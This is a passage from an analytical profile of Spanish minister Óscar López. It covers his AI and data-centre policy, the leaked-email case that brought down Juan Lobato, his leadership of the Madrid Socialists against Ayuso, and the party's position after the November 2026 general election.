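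Spain DC, the data-centre trade body, called the decree a "de facto ban" and is challenging it in court. According to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026), €67,000 million of investment is at risk, and the decree also imposes environmental and "digital sovereignty" obligations. Both this sum and the government's €5,000 million depend on how many of the planned centres would have gone ahead, and each side has an interest in a high figure. The Council of State, the government's senior legal advisory body, is a more neutral critic. The decree clashed with its opinion on more than ten points, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026).

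López generally answers such criticism by saying that Spain leads in both investment and regulation. The decree will test that claim, if it lasts. The courts may strike it down, and the next cabinet can repeal it without a vote in parliament because it is a royal decree.

### Authors and public employees

Writers, artists and other creators, by contrast, complain that the government has done too little to regulate the use of their work to train generative AI. The Ministry of Culture proposed a system of collective licences in late 2024 and withdrew it after many creators objected. Nearly two years after the proposal, regulation was still stalled and the cultural sector was losing patience, according to Qué!'s *La regulación de la IA generativa se atasca en el Gobierno* (2026). López was not the minister chiefly responsible, but he was the one who kept promising an ethical AI. His bill covered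 supervision, testing, penalties and the public sector, but not payment for authors. His argument that regulation does not hold back innovation does not address whether creators should have to give consent or be paid.

As minister for the civil service, López is also responsible for recruitment and pay in the central administration. The government called its 2026 recruitment plan a "historic" reinforcement that would bring in specialists to support the new AI delegates. The legal duty to appoint those delegates lapsed with the AI bill, but the specialist posts can still go ahead.

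In November 2025, López's ministry agreed with the unions UGT and CSIF to raise public employees' pay by 11% over 2025–2028. More than half of the increase falls in 2027 and 2028, so the next government will have to pay for that part.

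## How did he combine the ministry with leading the party in Madrid?

López had been a minister for less than three months when the PSOE-M lost its leader. Juan Lobato, who had led the federation since 2021, resigned on 27 November 2024 over messages he had received that March from Pilar Sánchez Acera, then López's chief of staff at the cabinet office. The messages were about the partner of Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the PP president of the Madrid region and one of the Sánchez government's fiercest opponents. López later replaced Lobato, with Sánchez Acera as his number two.

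### The messages that brought down Lobato

According to the tax agency, a company owned by Ayuso's partner, Alberto González Amador, had evaded €350,951 in corporation tax for 2020 and 2021. On 2 February 2024 his lawyer emailed prosecutors, admitting two tax offences and proposing a plea deal. News of the case broke on 12 March. The next evening El Mundo reported that prosecutors had offered González Amador a deal. Ayuso's chief of staff, Miguel Ángel Rodríguez, was telling journalists that prosecutors had withdrawn the offer on orders from above, a claim the Supreme Court later called gratuitous speculation. The lawyer's email showed that González Amador's side had proposed a deal first, so it was useful to anyone who wanted to rebut Rodríguez.

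Sánchez Acera, a member of the prime minister's staff, sent Lobato the email for use in the Madrid Assembly, the regional parliament. She was also secretary for institutional policy in his PSOE-M team, and part of that job was to give him ideas for parliamentary sessions, according to Crónica Económica's *Lobato se explica*. Lobato did not want to use the email until he had checked where it came from and whether the press had already published it.

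In October the Supreme Court opened a criminal case against the attorney general, Álvaro García Ortiz, over the leak. Lobato had a notary record his exchange with Sánchez Acera. He later said he wanted a private copy in case the court called him, to prove that both had acted on information from a legitimate source. The newspaper ABC revealed the notary visit on 25 November, according to El Cierre Digital. Lobato's explanation is plausible, but other Socialists could easily conclude that he had been keeping evidence against the prime minister's office.

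Lobato resigned two days later, after realising he had no support left, El País (2024) reported. In his resignation letter, Lobato (2024) wrote that he wanted to stop a "serious" confrontation and division that could only harm the party in Madrid. The few senior Socialists who defended him included Luis Tudanca, then leader of López's old federation in Castilla y León, and Emiliano García-Page, president of Castilla-La Mancha. García-Page said that no party membership obliges anyone to be an accomplice, according to El Cronista's *El presidente de Castilla La Mancha le dice a Lobato*. Lobato testified to the Supreme Court as a witness on 29 November.

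### What the courts found

The investigating judge, Ángel Hurtado, concluded that the attorney general's office had sent Sánchez Acera a copy of the email before the media published it, and that she had used it to instruct Lobato, according to El Cronista's *Crisis en el Gobierno*. His account came closest to involving López, but López appears in it only as her superior. The judges who heard the appeal against Hurtado's decision described the leak as a coordinated operation that García Ortiz had driven personally.

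The Supreme Court convicted García Ortiz on 20 November 2025, by five votes to two, of revealing confidential information. It barred him from the post for two years, fined him €7,200 and ordered him to pay González Amador €10,000. He resigned the following Monday, as JURIST's *Spain chief prosecutor resigns after criminal conviction* reported.

In its summary of the full judgment, published on 9 December, the Tribunal Supremo (2025) said that García Ortiz, or someone close to him acting with his knowledge, had given the email to the radio network Cadena SER. The evidence was circumstantial. He had urgently demanded the emails on the evening of 13 March 2024 and received this one at 21:59, and SER broadcast its contents at 23:25. He also erased his phone messages the day after the court opened the case. The court held that a press notice from his office on the morning of 14 March had made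 the leak official, and that a false news story did not entitle him to disclose confidential information in reply.

The two dissenting judges, Polo García and Ferrer García, would have acquitted García Ortiz. In *Voto particular*, they give a different timeline, in which a journalist at elDiario.es had the email by 6 March and the SER reporter saw it at about 15:40 on 13 March, more than six hours before García Ortiz received it. If several journalists already had the email, Sánchez Acera could have got it from the press, which is where Lobato says it came from.

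The Supreme Court made no finding against López, who was not a defendant. Its summary of the proven facts mentions neither him nor Sánchez Acera. She does appear in the court's reasoning, as the person who sent Lobato the email and as a witness who had wiped her phone around the same time as García Ortiz. The judges used that timing to reject García Ortiz's claim that he had merely been following data-protection rules.

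Lobato has said he does not know whether López's chief of staff acted on López's orders. López may have known what she was doing, but her job title does not prove that he did. It is still fair to ask why someone so senior at the Moncloa palace was supplying material for a regional debate, though she also held a party post in Madrid, which partly explains it.

### Taking over the federation

A steering committee ran the PSOE-M after Lobato left, and López was already the favourite to succeed him before the party's national congress met in Seville, according to El Cronista's *Frente a la nueva crisis del PSOE madrileño, Sánchez cierra filas*. He became secretary-general in December as the only candidate, which left members no choice even though they had gained the right to elect their leaders ten years earlier. Socialist sources cited in The Objective's *Juan Lobato* later said that Ferraz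 had a "consensus candidate" for another post and was repeating the method it had used in Madrid.

López offered the federation experience and a close relationship with Sánchez, though he had made his regional career in Castilla y León. He aimed to win back town halls and the regional government. A regional congress early in 2025 confirmed him as leader. El Cronista's *Pedro Sánchez exigió la dimisión de Ayuso* reported that Sánchez closed the congress by attacking Ayuso, saying there were reasons to demand a resignation "as big as a penthouse", a hint at the flat she shared with González Amador.

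The PP had attacked López over the leak before the party congress. On 11 December 2024 one of its deputies, Pedro Muñoz Abrines, told him in Congress that after six years in the cabinet office and the government he had become a star pupil of "totalitarian propaganda", according to the PP (2024). López had in fact spent less than three and a half years in the two jobs.

López gave the PP a better target by making Sánchez Acera secretary of organisation, because she was the one colleague whose name was sure to remind people how his predecessor fell. In February 2025 Noelia Núñez, a member of the PP's national leadership, said the Madrid Socialists were either buying Sánchez Acera's silence or rewarding criminal conduct, according to PP's *Noelia Núñez critica que el PSOE de Madrid promocione el delito* (2025). Núñez offered no evidence for the first accusation, and the second had no basis because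 no court has convicted Sánchez Acera of anything.

### Opposing Ayuso

López built his candidacy around housing, health and education, according to Qué!'s *Óscar López supera los avales y se convierte en el candidato* (2026). These are sensible subjects for an opposition leader in Madrid because the regional government runs the hospitals and schools and has wide powers over housing. Ayuso therefore cannot easily blame the state for all the problems in these areas.

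Housing is the hardest of the three for him. The Socialists have led the national government since 2018, and many voters will want to know why homes are still so expensive. López can reply that the PP helped defeat the government's last two housing decrees in Congress, but he would still need to explain what a Socialist regional government could do without those decrees.

Many of his public clashes with Ayuso were about her conduct rather than her policies. After she spent a weekend at an official chalet in the Guadarrama mountains, he said that she paid for neither her usual home nor her holiday one, and reasonably asked why the regional government had bought the property. El Cronista's *El PSOE acusa a Ayuso de usar de forma ilegal una propiedad* reported his remarks.

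He also demanded immediate dismissals in the Madrid PP over allegations of sexual and workplace harassment against the mayor of Móstoles, a large town south of the capital. López said that the regional party's leaders had known of the complaint and had urged the woman not to go to court, according to El Cronista's *Óscar López exige dimisiones en el PP de Madrid*. He accused the PP of applying the presumption of innocence differently depending on the party involved. The subject was awkward for López because he was in charge of the Socialist party's organisation in 2013, when it took Ponferrada with the vote of a convicted harasser, and he did not resign.

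### Two jobs at once

The PP also objected that ministers who led regional parties were using their office for electoral ends. Besides López in Madrid, ministers led the Socialist federations in Andalusia, Aragon, the Valencian Community and the Canary Islands in 2025.

Part of the charge is hard to dispute, because a minister gets far more coverage than an opposition politician with no seat in the regional parliament. The civil-service half of his portfolio was especially useful in Madrid, where the state has more employees than in any other region. These advantages don't show that he took decisions as minister, or spent public money, to win votes there. The 2025 pay agreement, for example, covered public employees throughout Spain.

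The best defence of the arrangement is that Ayuso has a similar one. She runs the regional government and leads the PP in Madrid, with a larger local budget and more local publicity than López had. Sánchez also led both his party and the government. An objection to combining party and government posts in itself would therefore apply to most of Spain's leading politicians.

López sometimes mixed the two roles. At a meeting of the PSOE-M's regional committee, he announced that he would not attend Ayuso's ceremony for 2 May, the region's official holiday, because he never went where he was not invited. He would instead join an open-air party organised by the PSOE in a Madrid park. Crónica Económica described the ceremony as marking a complete break between the national and regional governments. The dispute over protocol involved López as a minister, and it became an occasion for a party event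 that involved him as leader of the PSOE-M.

It is harder to tell whether his ministerial work suffered. The AI governance bill moved slowly while he was leading the PSOE-M, but this is weak evidence of neglect because many bills take as long under ministers with only one job.

### Candidate for the region

López became the Socialist candidate for the regional presidency on 11 July 2026. He was the only person to present the endorsements needed to enter the primary, according to RTVE's *López se batirá con Ayuso en las autonómicas* (2026), and he had far more than the minimum, according to Público's *Óscar López, elegido candidato de los socialistas madrileños para competir contra Ayuso* (2026). That suggests an organised and fairly united federation, though members again had no choice of candidate. Members in the city of Madrid did have a choice, because Reyes Maroto, a former minister,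 and Enma López both qualified for the mayoral primary.

The PP has governed the Madrid region since 1995, and in May 2023 it won 70 of the 135 seats in the Assembly. The PSOE won 27, the same number as Más Madrid, a regional party to its left that received slightly more votes. López therefore had to overtake Más Madrid as well as end the PP's absolute majority. He has admitted that winning will be "very difficult".

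In late September the PSOE-M launched its campaign for 2027 around its mayors and the towns south of the capital, as Europa Press' *PSOE de Madrid se lanza a 2027 con el sur como brújula* (2026) reported. The south was an obvious choice because its industrial and commuter towns had voted Socialist for so long that journalists call them the "red belt". Just over a week after the launch, Sánchez called the general election.

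### The election of 29 November 2026

López did not stand in the general election. He announced on television on 7 October that he would campaign for Sánchez but stay off the list for Congress, because he would put all his energy into achieving change in Madrid, according to Barrionuevo (2026), in *Óscar López se baja de la lista del PSOE al Congreso*. His name was not among the 38 on the list that the PSOE-M approved a week later. Sánchez headed that list and Sánchez Acera was fourth, according to Gacetín Madrid's *Margarita Robles, Félix Bolaños y Marlaska encabezarán la lista del PSOE* (2026). Antonio Hernando, López's former deputy at the cabinet office and by then a secretary of state in his ministry, stood for the Senate.

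López stayed off the list, although eleven ministers stood, according to Sordo (2026), in *Sánchez ya tiene las listas del PSOE para el 29N*. A high place in Madrid would almost certainly have given him a seat, and with it a salary and a platform in opposition. But he would also have had to explain why he was asking for votes for one parliament while preparing to run for another.

The PP and Vox together won 186 of the 350 seats in Congress, ten more than a majority, as Europa Press' *Más Madrid asegura que no se rendirá* (2026) reported. The PSOE lost five seats and came first only in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the Canary Islands, according to Europa Press' *El PSOE vuelve a ser segunda fuerza, pierde cinco escaños* (2026). As of 4 December, the last seat in eight provinces still depended on votes from abroad, so these totals could change slightly.

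In Madrid the Socialists kept their 10 seats. The PP won 17, with 40.01% of the vote, according to Europa Press' *El PP de Ayuso contiene a Vox y afianza su liderazgo* (2026). Keeping its seats there was a respectable result for a party losing power nationally, and the PSOE-M presented it as one.

The local results were much worse for López. Europa Press' *PSOE mantiene sus 10 escaños pero se descompone su 'cinturón rojo'* (2026) reported that the PSOE came first in only two towns of the red belt. López had based his regional campaign on the red belt two months earlier. Voters may behave differently in May, when popular Socialist mayors will be on the ballot and Sánchez will not. But López cannot win the region without the south, and these results suggest he lacks the support he needs there.

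### After Sánchez

Sánchez resigned as party leader on 30 November. According to Cruz Martín (2026), in *Un PSOE huérfano de Sánchez, ante el reto de reinventarse*, he will not take up his seat in Congress, though he remains acting prime minister. The seat should pass to Vicente Montávez, who is eleventh on the Madrid list and in charge of strategy and programmes at the PSOE-M. López's team will therefore have at least two people in Congress, although López himself will not be there.

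The outgoing national leadership proposed a 22-member steering committee under Francina Armengol, the speaker of Congress in the last parliament. According to *Los 22 nombres de la Gestora del PSOE* (Barquin, 2026), the regional secretaries-general had agreed on it unanimously, and the federal committee was due to ratify it on 5 December. López is not a member, but his cabinet post does not explain his absence, because Jordi Hereu, the acting industry minister, represents Catalonia. Madrid's representative is Sánchez Acera, López's closest colleague, which gives him a link to the interim leadership while he concentrates on his own election.

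López has lost the patron who brought him back to the centre of power, and he will lose the ministry when a new government takes office. Until then, as an acting minister, he can handle only routine business. Afterwards he will hold no public office, whereas he had a seat in Congress during his first years as leader in Castilla y León. His main competitor on the left, Mónica García, who is Más Madrid's choice for the regional election, will also lose her post as acting health minister, but Ayuso will still run the regional government.

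The day after the general election, the PSOE-M said López would focus "100%" on Madrid ahead of the May 2027 regional election, according to Europa Press' *PSOE-M destaca que mantienen escaños* (2026).
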